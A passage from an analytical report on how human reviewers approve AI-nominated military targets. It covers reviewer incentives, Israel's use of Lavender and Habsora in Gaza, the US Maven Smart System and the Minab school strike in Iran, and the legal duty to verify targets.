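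Goddard and colleagues also list giving people information instead of a recommendation. In the earlier example, the screen would then show the reviewer the vehicle's outline, its recent movements and the radio intercept, without the words "rocket launcher". The reviewer would have to work out what the vehicle was, which takes longer than agreeing with a label.

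## How quotas and tempo pressure produce approvals

Reviewers may approve a strike even when they suspect the software is wrong, because only a rejection would get them in trouble with a superior. An army can create this incentive unintentionally, for instance by judging its staff on how many targets they produce.

### The reviewer's costs

Suppose reviewers care only about what a decision will cost them personally. Rejecting a nomination always costs something, such as a form to fill in or a complaint from above. Approving it costs something only if the nomination turns out to be wrong. A reviewer then does better to reject when:

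chance of error > cost of rejecting ÷ cost of a wrong approval

If the penalty is 1 for rejecting a nomination and 20 for a wrong approval, a reviewer minimizes the expected penalty by rejecting when the chance of error is above 5%. If the penalty for a wrong approval falls to 4, that threshold rises to 25%. A reviewer who sees a 10% chance of error will reject the nomination in the first case and approve it in the second.

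The table applies both thresholds to 1,000 invented nominations, and assumes that the reviewer estimates every chance of error correctly.

| Chance of error | Nominations | Wrong ones | Threshold 5% | Threshold 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | Approves | Approves |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | Rejects | Approves |
| 20% | 70 | 14 | Rejects | Approves |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Mistaken attacks | | | 14 | 48 |

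Rejections fall from 300 to 30, and mistaken attacks more than triple, although the reviewer has no bias at all.

Making rejections more burdensome has the same effect. If the penalty stays at 20 but the burden of rejecting rises from 1 to 5, the threshold is again 25%. An army can do this by accident if it requires a written reason for every rejection but none for an approval. In a cell with two minutes per case, a ten-minute explanation takes the time allotted to five other nominations.

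The penalty for a wrong approval also applies only if somebody discovers the mistake. If the penalty is 80 and the chance of discovery is 25%, the expected penalty is 20. If the chance falls to 5%, the expected penalty is 4. An army that stops checking whom its strikes have killed, as Israel's reportedly did for junior militants, therefore makes its reviewers more willing to approve strikes, even if its approval rules stay the same.

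In the extreme case, the reviewer faces a larger penalty for rejecting a nomination than for wrongly approving one. With penalties of 5 and 4, the reviewer would reject only if the chance of error exceeded 125%, which is impossible. The reviewer will approve even a nomination that he or she knows to be wrong, so every approval is nominal.

Real reviewers rarely calculate like this, and most would also hate to kill a stranger by mistake, a feeling no superior can remove. The model shows only which way a rule pushes them.

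### The Targeting Directorate

The IDF set up its Targeting Directorate in 2019 and staffed it with hundreds of soldiers and analysts. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* mentions a shortage of targets when hostilities began. The directorate uses AI to turn drone footage, intercepted communications and other data into targets much faster than analysts could alone.

Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's chief of staff until January 2023, said in a November 2022 speech that the army now produced a year's worth of targets "in a month or two" (JNS, *IDF identifies as many targets in a month*). After he retired, he said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that during the 11-day war of May 2021 the directorate generated 100 a day and the army attacked half of them (Ynetnews, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*).

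The first claim implies that output rose six- to twelvefold, and the second that it rose 730-fold. In 2022 Kochavi may have been averaging over several fronts, and in 2023 describing only Gaza at war. The second claim roughly fits an Israeli commander's statement, cited by the Washington Post, that data science had helped the army hit 450 targets in that war. At 100 targets a day for all 11 days, the directorate would have produced 1,100, and half of that is 550. All these figures measure how fast the directorate worked, so they can't be used to judge how often it was right.

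*A mass assassination factory*, published by +972 Magazine in November 2023, quotes a source who worked in the Israeli army's Targets Administrative Division: "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". This person described working quickly from a checklist, with no time to examine a target in depth. A former intelligence officer said that someone looks over the targets before each attack but doesn't need to spend long on them.

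If that is accurate, the analyst got as much credit for a wrong target as for a right one, because the credit came before anyone had struck it. Rejecting a doubtful file lowered the analyst's output by one, and passing it on had consequences for the analyst only if somebody later traced the mistake back.

### When the target list runs low

Reviewers face more pressure when an army attacks targets faster than it can find new ones. +972 Magazine compiled counts of the targets Israel attacked in five campaigns in Gaza.

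| Campaign | Targets attacked | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Intelligence sources told the magazine that the air force had attacked 100 to 200 targets a day in 2014 and 2021, and had nothing of military value left to bomb within three weeks in 2014 and within ten days in 2021. In 2023 it attacked at more than twice that rate for five weeks.

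Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reports that early in the 2023 war the directorate was producing about 150 targets a day and the army had already struck over 12,000. That averages roughly 440 a day over about the first four weeks, so new targets could replace only about a third of those struck. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that when the target bank ran low, the IDF used Habsora to quickly generate hundreds more, which let the campaign continue uninterrupted.

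A rejection is more noticeable when the target bank is small. If the bank holds five approved targets rather than 5,000 and a squadron is waiting, a rejection may leave an aircraft without a mission, and the reviewer will have to explain why.

As its stock of prepared targets ran down, the IDF appears to have shifted towards dynamic strikes, which hit targets as they emerge. RUSI points out that these strikes leave less time to estimate the harm to civilians. A shortage of prepared targets can therefore shorten the review as well as make rejections unwelcome.

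An army that runs short of targets can also bomb less. The IDF's *Operational Targets* (2024) reports about 32,000 targets struck from the air in Gaza by 2 April 2024. If the first 15,000 were all air strikes, the army struck the other 17,000 over 144 days, or about 118 a day. The war had changed, with ground troops in Gaza and a week's ceasefire during this period, but the army could evidently fight at about a quarter of its earlier pace.

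### Pressure without a known quota

The officers who spoke to +972 describe constant demands for more targets. Officer B. told Abraham that superiors "really shouted at us" to bring more. None of the officers mentions a formal quota, meaning an order to produce or approve a certain number of targets in a given time.

Another of Abraham's sources had internalized the pressure and acted without an order. He added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked targets to their homes, "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, he thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank.

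Informal pressure to do more may be harder to control than a quota, because it gives lawyers no explicit instruction to challenge and sets no number after which people can slow down.

*Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* summarises a report by the Israeli journalist Nahum Barnea that contains the closest thing to a numerical quota. Barnea's unnamed sources said that Prime Minister Netanyahu banged on the table and asked, "Why not 5,000?" When told that the army lacked the intelligence for so many strikes, he reportedly replied that he wasn't interested in targets and told it to bomb houses. The account is second-hand, and an angry remark in a meeting is not a quota. If it is accurate, though, the generals present would have learned that he did not want to hear that they lacked intelligence.

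The most direct form of pressure is an order to adopt the machine's list. Abraham's sources said that from about two weeks into the war, they had to treat Lavender's classification of someone as a militant essentially as an order. This goes further than permission to skip a check, because an officer who looked at the evidence and refused would have to justify disobedience. Such an order would contradict the independent examination that the IDF says it requires. The text of whatever the officers received in October 2023 would show whether they were given one.

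The sources also disagree about whether targets were scarce. B. said his unit finished its targets very quickly. Another officer, C., said the targets never ended, because when a strike fell through there were "another 36,000 waiting". Both could be right, since a man on the list could be struck only when he was at home and the expected civilian deaths were within the limit. But if C. is right, the campaign lost almost nothing when a reviewer rejected one junior militant, and any pressure on the reviewer to approve came from superiors rather than from military need.

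Objecting to the software itself may also have been risky. Three people told the Post that a reorganisation of Unit 8200 had removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. A former senior official said commanders couldn't tell from intelligence reports whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. Commanders who can't see this difference are less likely to ask about it, and an analyst who raises it must do so alone.

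### Body counts in Vietnam and points in Ukraine

The US Army in Vietnam had no moving front line to measure its progress by, so commanders relied heavily on the number of enemy dead. High counts helped officers' careers. Units usually counted their own kills, and they could raise the total by listing a dead villager as a guerrilla.

During Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. The division attributed the gap partly to kills at night and from the air, when soldiers could not collect weapons. An internal Army inquiry later estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. Units were scored by body count, and checking whether the dead were civilians could only lower that score, so they had an incentive not to check.

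Ukraine's points scheme for drone units, which began in 2024, also rewards results but requires units to upload video of their strikes as proof. Officials verify the footage, and units exchange their points for drones and other equipment. In 2025 a destroyed tank was worth up to 40 points. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister responsible, said that raising the reward for killing a soldier from two points to six had doubled the number of kills in a month. Some of the increase may have come from units filming and submitting more of their strikes, but his claim still suggests that crews respond quickly to changes in the reward.

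The scheme improves the checking of claimed kills more than the checking of targets. The video makes it hard to invent a kill, and the officials who verify it don't belong to the unit that benefits, but they see the footage only after the strike. A crew that hits a civilian car by mistake has no reason to upload the recording, and the mistake affects its points no more than a miss would.

The Israeli directorate reportedly gave credit earlier than either of these systems. American units had to report a body and Ukrainian units have to show a hit, but an analyst in the directorate could raise the count with a file on a house that nobody had yet attacked. The comparison is limited because a reviewer judges targets that someone else chose, while soldiers in Vietnam chose many of their own, as drone crews in Ukraine do.

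### Whether the reviewer or the procedure is to blame

RUSI suggests that if reviews in Gaza were as short as reported, the cause was probably a mixture of automation bias, pressure to create and approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. That is plausible, but these causes need different remedies. Training can help reviewers who trust the machine too much, but it does little for those who already see the risk and approve because of their orders.

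In the cost model, bias changes the reviewer's estimate of the chance of error, while procedure changes the threshold, which is the highest chance of error the reviewer will accept. Suppose a nomination has a 20% chance of being wrong. A reviewer with a 5% threshold may approve it because the software's good reputation leads them to estimate the risk at 3%. Another reviewer estimates the risk correctly but approves because their threshold is 25%. Both approvals look the same in the records, so an investigator would need other evidence to tell whether bias or procedure led to each one.

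| Evidence | If reviewers trust the machine too much | If the procedure drives approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' private estimates of the chance of error | Much too low | Roughly right, but they approve anyway |
| The same cases without the software's verdict | More rejections of wrong nominations | Little change |
| A rule that approvals need a written reason too | Little change | More rejections |
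| The date when checks became shorter | Gradual, as trust grows | Sudden, after an order |

None of these tests is perfect. For example, having to write a reason might also make a trusting reviewer look more closely. An army could run the first three on old cases without putting anyone at risk.

The testimony from Gaza contains signs of both causes. Officers stopped making the early checks as they came to rely on Lavender, which suggests growing trust. But B. also told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", so he knew that his check achieved almost nothing. Another source said the protocol was to go ahead without being sure about an individual, because the results were statistically acceptable.

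The army loosened some rules about two weeks before it reportedly adopted Lavender's lists, so trust in Lavender cannot explain those changes. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership issued an order letting mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, which summarises the investigation, adds that the army struck targets with less intelligence than in earlier conflicts. The order concerned harm to bystanders, not the target's identity, but it removed a reason for rejecting a strike.

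Officers who regret the deaths they approved may stress their orders. In GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham says that his work concentrates on "the protocol itself" and on decisions from high up, so he was looking for procedural causes. But he also says that some of his sources see nothing wrong with what they did, and they would have less need of an excuse. By contrast, the IDF says its directives required an independent examination. If they did, whoever skipped it broke the rules.

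On balance, the testimony suggests that procedure was the main cause of approvals for junior targets. If the reported rule was to confirm only that the target was a man, an officer with no automation bias who followed it would have approved the same men. The bias may have been among commanders, who may have trusted the sample of Lavender's results more than it deserved. Their subordinates would then have had to act on that trust whether or not they shared it.

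### The military case for tempo

Slow approval can also kill people. Ynetnews reports that a sensor detected a Hamas squad preparing to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli soldiers. Staff at the target bank gathered more intelligence and found a nearby jet, which hit the squad within six minutes. The soldiers were unharmed. The IDF supplied the footage and had an interest in telling a success story, but the danger of delay is real, and a half-hour review would have come too late to help those soldiers.

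One supporter of the technology, Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. The war had lasted 14 months when the Post published his remark, but his claim is hard to test because nobody knows how long a slower campaign would have taken. Tal Mimran, the former legal adviser, told the Post that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but not its quality.

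Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what it prevents and what it allows. Suppose 5 of 100 nominations of mobile rocket launchers are wrong. A ten-minute check catches 3 of the wrong ones, but 10 real launchers drive away during the checks. If a mistaken attack kills four people and an escaped launcher later kills one on average, the check prevents 12 deaths and allows 10. If an escaped launcher kills two, the check allows 20 deaths, and the army should find a faster check or use none.

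The case for speed is strong with the anti-tank squad because the men were aiming a missile, which both identified them as combatants and made the strike urgent. It is much weaker for a man on Lavender's list. His name was in the database before he came home, so a reviewer could have spent half an hour on his file beforehand without delaying the strike.

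## What is known of review in US targeting with the Maven Smart System

The United States relied on AI to help choose targets in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That morning, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Reporters have since learned a good deal about how the school ended up on the target list, but much less about how American staff reviewed targets in general. No public account of that review is as detailed as officer B.'s description of his checks in Gaza.

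### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage by computer. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations) uses the system.

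With Maven, the lorry from the earlier example would take roughly this path:

1. Software detects the lorry in drone footage and marks it on a map.
2. An operator clicks on the mark and moves it into a workflow, where it becomes a nomination for commanders to consider.
3. The system proposes a unit to carry out the strike, a weapon and a route.
4. A commander approves the strike, and the unit receives its orders.
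5. After the attack, the system goes through the damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

Maven is a decision support system, so a person has to carry out the fourth step. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN article, Lyngaas reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Some of the time Maven saves was therefore spent on clerical work.

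Since late 2024, Maven has also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Reports differ on how much it does. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that it scans and summarises documents. Lyngaas's sources say that such tools flagged potential targets for commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the largest role, saying that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

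These descriptions may overlap, because a model that summarised and ranked 1,000 sites already on an American list could be said to have suggested them all. It matters whether analysts had studied a site for years or software had found it the night before, but the reports don't make clear how many of the 1,000 were of each kind. The role of language models may have changed since. Klare reports that the government has barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and others instead.

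### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She reported in 2024 that, with Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the output of a cell of some 2,000 in the Iraq war.

The figure measures how many people it takes to produce a given amount of targeting work, not how carefully they check each target or how many wrong targets they approve. The corps had developed its methods in exercises, where mistakenly targeting a school kills no one.

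If a hundredth of the staff handles the same number of targets, staff time per target also falls to a hundredth. A target that once took 20 hours of work would take 12 minutes. This is harmless if the lost time went on copying coordinates and waiting for files to open, but dangerous if it included someone comparing old photographs with new ones. The ratio of 20 staff to 2,000 would be the same in either case.

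### The tempo of the Iran campaign

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, NDTV's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Israel reportedly attacked 429 targets a day in the first five weeks of its war in Gaza, although the two militaries may count targets differently.

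The system could apparently have handled targets faster. General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command (the headquarters responsible for the Middle East) until 2025, said his staff had built a system able to handle over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, "with the capacity to do even more". His successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, used the system against Iran.

Officials have answered questions about this pace by stressing that people decide. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions." RTÉ reported that Cooper said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, but that AI could turn work that took hours or even days into seconds.

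Hegseth's statement is probably true, but it would be true of any decision support system, including one whose users approved every proposal without reading it. A Pentagon official went further and told CNN that the department's 2023 directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz has pointed out that the directive does not require a human in the loop.

### Time spent per target

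None of the officials or reporters cited here say how long the US military takes to review a target. Cooper's "seconds" refers to processing data. NDTV reports that Maven cut hours of work to minutes, but that work includes more than the review.

Many people worked on the list of 1,000 targets for the first day, and they began long before the strikes. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 gives 86 seconds per target, but that would be the review time only if one person had checked every target in turn on the day. If 20 reviewers had each spent 12 hours on the list, each target would have had about 14 minutes. With 200 reviewers, it would have had nearly two and a half hours. The number of reviewers isn't public.

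Review also depends on the kind of target. Albergotti's sources distinguish deliberate targets, which the military selects in advance, from those that emerge during the fighting. Central Command keeps a list of deliberate targets in Iran that analysts have compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers usually check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. For example, an Iranian factory on the list could have received hours of review in 2015 and two minutes in February 2026.

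Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, but they did not say by how much.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school, Shajarah Tayyebeh, stood on land in Minab that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* dates the school's separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates its separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. In 2026, the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the base.

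At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late.

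The New York Times reported that the planners also used satellite imagery that was seven years old and did not show the school. This is puzzling, because imagery of that age would date from 2019, and NDTV describes a commercial image from 2018 that already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The planners' imagery may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show these features. Or people may have looked at the playground and taken it for a naval facility because it was labelled as one in the file.

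Several people could still have caught the mistake in the final stages.

| Check | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| Central Command officers prepare the coordinates | They used the Defense Intelligence Agency's data without checking it against current images |
| Target vetting, an optional test of the underlying intelligence | Unknown whether anyone requested it |
| Last look, 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Unknown whether anyone asked for software to compare old and new images |
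| Review by a specialist in preventing civilian harm | Did not happen, and was not mandatory |
| Legal review | Would have relied on the same outdated label |
| Commander's approval | The strike went ahead |

Vetting was the step designed to prevent this problem. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. If the vetting did take place, it missed a school that had been visible in satellite images for years, which would be at least as worrying as skipping it.

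Staff cuts help explain the missing specialist. Officials told Bloomberg that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Even if the review had been mandatory, that person could have spent only 2.4 minutes on each of 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career that had declined over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

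The Pentagon has not named the people who approved the target. According to Just Security, targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander share the duty to verify a target under American doctrine. A lawyer who received a file with a military label and an old photograph had little reason to object, so the lawyer's approval was probably nominal with respect to the building's identity. The officers who prepared the coordinates, however, could have asked for a recent image. Their decision was careless rather than nominal, because it could realistically have been different.

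Lack of time is a poor excuse for either. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets differs from responding to an attack, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. The target was a fixed building whose label had been wrong for about ten years, so the hurried final days can explain at most why nobody caught the error at the end.

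It is unclear whether anyone could have limited the harm after the attack began. NDTV reports that two missiles hit the school compound, while Just Security reports three. According to Just Security, the principal moved children to a prayer room after the first missile, and the second hit that room. Operators can redirect newer Tomahawks in flight, but that would help only if someone learned in time what the first one had hit. Just Security says the investigation should establish whether anyone reassessed the target between the missiles.

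### Whether AI contributed

Early reports attributed the error to people. Former military officials and others familiar with aspects of the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. A week earlier, officials had told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive role in choosing the target.

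Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school. Reuters did find it in Iranian business listings. This is a good argument for having the software run such searches, but a program that reads only the official database will repeat any errors in it.

Bloomberg's later investigation drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, including some involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It remains unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error.

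If both accounts are accurate, the staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility. The reviewers would then have made an error of omission by treating the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data was sound. Palantir has reportedly since changed the system to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Whether this would have saved the school depends on whether the new function can read data from tools like the one that held the 2019 note.

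The two lines of evidence are compatible. People let the label go out of date, and that error did not depend on Maven, but Maven may have made other people less likely to notice it. Officials told Bloomberg that the school was entered into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day, so the software may also have made an outdated entry more prominent.

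Some headlines go well beyond this. NDTV's title puts an AI kill chain "behind" the strike, although the officials NDTV cites describe over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* more cautiously describes AI as part of a human targeting process. No report so far shows that software chose the school by itself or that the reviewers took only seconds. They could have studied the file for an hour and still approved the strike if everything in it was from before the school opened.

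### The death toll and the inquiry

The best-documented death toll comes from Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. Its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives a range of 157 to 168 deaths. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under.

The prosecutor in Minab gave almost the same total in April, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). He counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and the unborn child of one of them. Earlier figures were higher. Iranian authorities had told the New York Times that at least 175 people died, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) notes, and Iranian state media had reported at least 168 children killed. The figure of 168 equals the top of Airwars' range for all the dead, so it may include adults.

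The Pentagon began its inquiry in March, and that month the press reported its preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. In early July, an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school site. CNN reported the same month that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Without waiting for the Americans, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports.

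The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article from mid-October, gives the latest known state of the inquiry. Officials said it had been nearly complete for several months, but advisers to Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completion, but this would achieve little as long as the Pentagon could say the report wasn't complete.

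### Civilian deaths after Maven's arrival in Somalia

A strike on one school can't show whether Maven makes mistaken strikes more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, looked for an answer in Somalia, where, according to Manson, US forces began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes from the two years before and the two years after that date. The table gives the figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) and adds the deaths per strike.

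| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians if the deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39. The other 19 or so came from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of harmful strikes from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily be chance, because those shares are based on only about nine and just over 30 harmful strikes, respectively.

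Software that finds targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes, but Maven wasn't the only change. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rule that strikes there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and contractors took on a larger role. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each, even without AI.

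Shabibi acknowledges that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. Central Command has, however, confirmed that Maven helped identify the targets of some later strikes in Iraq, which Airwars describes as the first such public statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon has since admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes.

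The study's more modest conclusion is better supported. Shabibi writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, his version for the Intercept, that there is no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures don't support that claim, but they can't rule it out either, since looser rules could have hidden an improvement in accuracy.

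According to Manson, Maven's first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Bot Mutiny notes that these figures may not apply to Somalia, since the models had trained on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

Even a correct detection can lead to a mistaken attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the commander misjudged who was in a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

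## What law and policy require of the human who approves

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires people to check their targets, including targets that software has proposed. It does not forbid every attack that turns out to be a mistake. Whether the commander at Barisha acted lawfully therefore depends more on what the commander did to find out who was in the vehicle than on who was in it.

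### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it to do "everything feasible" to check that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under two other articles, an attacker who is unsure must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or school is not in military use.

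The word "feasible" makes the duty depend on the situation. A related treaty on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones. A targeting cell with a warehouse on its list can do far more than the crew of a ship under missile attack. Lawyers judge the effort by what people knew or could reasonably have found out at the time.

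More than 170 states have ratified the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Most lawyers regard the basic duty to verify as customary law, which binds all states. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has said that commanders must presume people and objects to be protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. States still disagree about the details. At UN talks in September 2026, Türkiye, which is also outside the protocol, said it did not accept every "must" in the draft as settled customary law, according to a UN transcript.

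The duty to verify a target stays with the people who use a decision support system, because software has no legal obligations. The system's nomination of a target is information, like an analyst's report. A commander may rely on either without repeating all the work, but only if there are good grounds to think it reliable and no feasible check would settle a remaining doubt. The law doesn't require everyone in the chain to verify the target, but someone must, however many people sign.

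Commanders bear part of the duty. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets. It also examined the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. CIA officers had mislocated the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake did not show the embassy's current location. The committee thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had misinformed them.

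The 1999 case clearly resembles the outdated label on the school in Minab, but the same excuse may be weaker now. If software can compare an old satellite image with a new one in seconds, that check is feasible for far more targets than it was in 1999. Tools that speed up target nominations can therefore raise the legal standard of verification.

Officer B.'s 20-second check is hard to reconcile with the duty if nobody else examined the intelligence, because it was feasible to look at the evidence behind the score. If an analyst had already examined each case independently, as the IDF says its rules require, B.'s check might have been redundant but harmless. Whether the duty was met therefore depends on what the whole chain did to verify the target. A state can breach the duty even if no individual committed a war crime, which normally requires intent or recklessness.

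### What the American standard leaves open

The Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" governs how weapon systems are designed, not how carefully someone must read a target file. The United States told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It also distinguished judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. On this view, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding to launch a missile that then guides itself more accurately than a person could.

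This leaves open who must exercise the judgment, on what information and for how long. The reviewer who sees the words "rocket launcher" but no images gives only nominal approval. An official could still argue that the necessary judgment came earlier, when a commander tested the software and decided which targets it might nominate, and nothing in the phrase itself refutes this argument.

The gap is wider for software that only recommends targets, because the directive is about weapons. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, writes that the United States has not expressly adopted a universal standard for AI in targeting. He wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control and stop using "the loop" as a test, because the term doesn't specify how good human involvement must be and encourages officials to add a person to a process without asking what that person contributes. He thinks the Pentagon already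 applies something like meaningful human control, but only piecemeal.

Some US rules require a human in the loop. A 2024 White House framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that the rules of engagement for countering drones still required a human in the loop, and that his side had no authority to do without one. Such rules can be strict, but each covers only one kind of weapon or operation, and a commander or president can change them. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop "for every autonomous decision".

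The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 pushed the armed forces to adopt AI faster and to seek contracts that permit any lawful use. It did not introduce a general requirement for a human in the loop or a minimum standard of review. In June, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive, which could change the wording for weapons but would cover systems like Maven only if it extended the directive's scope.

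### Meaningful human control and its two conditions

The British group Article 36, named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review the legality of new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In 2016 Heather Roff and the group's Richard Moyes argued that a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, without being clearly aware of the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. Article 36 (2025) warned in a briefing for the UN talks that automation bias creates a risk of "nominal human decision-making". It called this a completely different issue from harmful bias in systems that target people, since a machine could treat all groups equally and still have a supervisor who never questions it.

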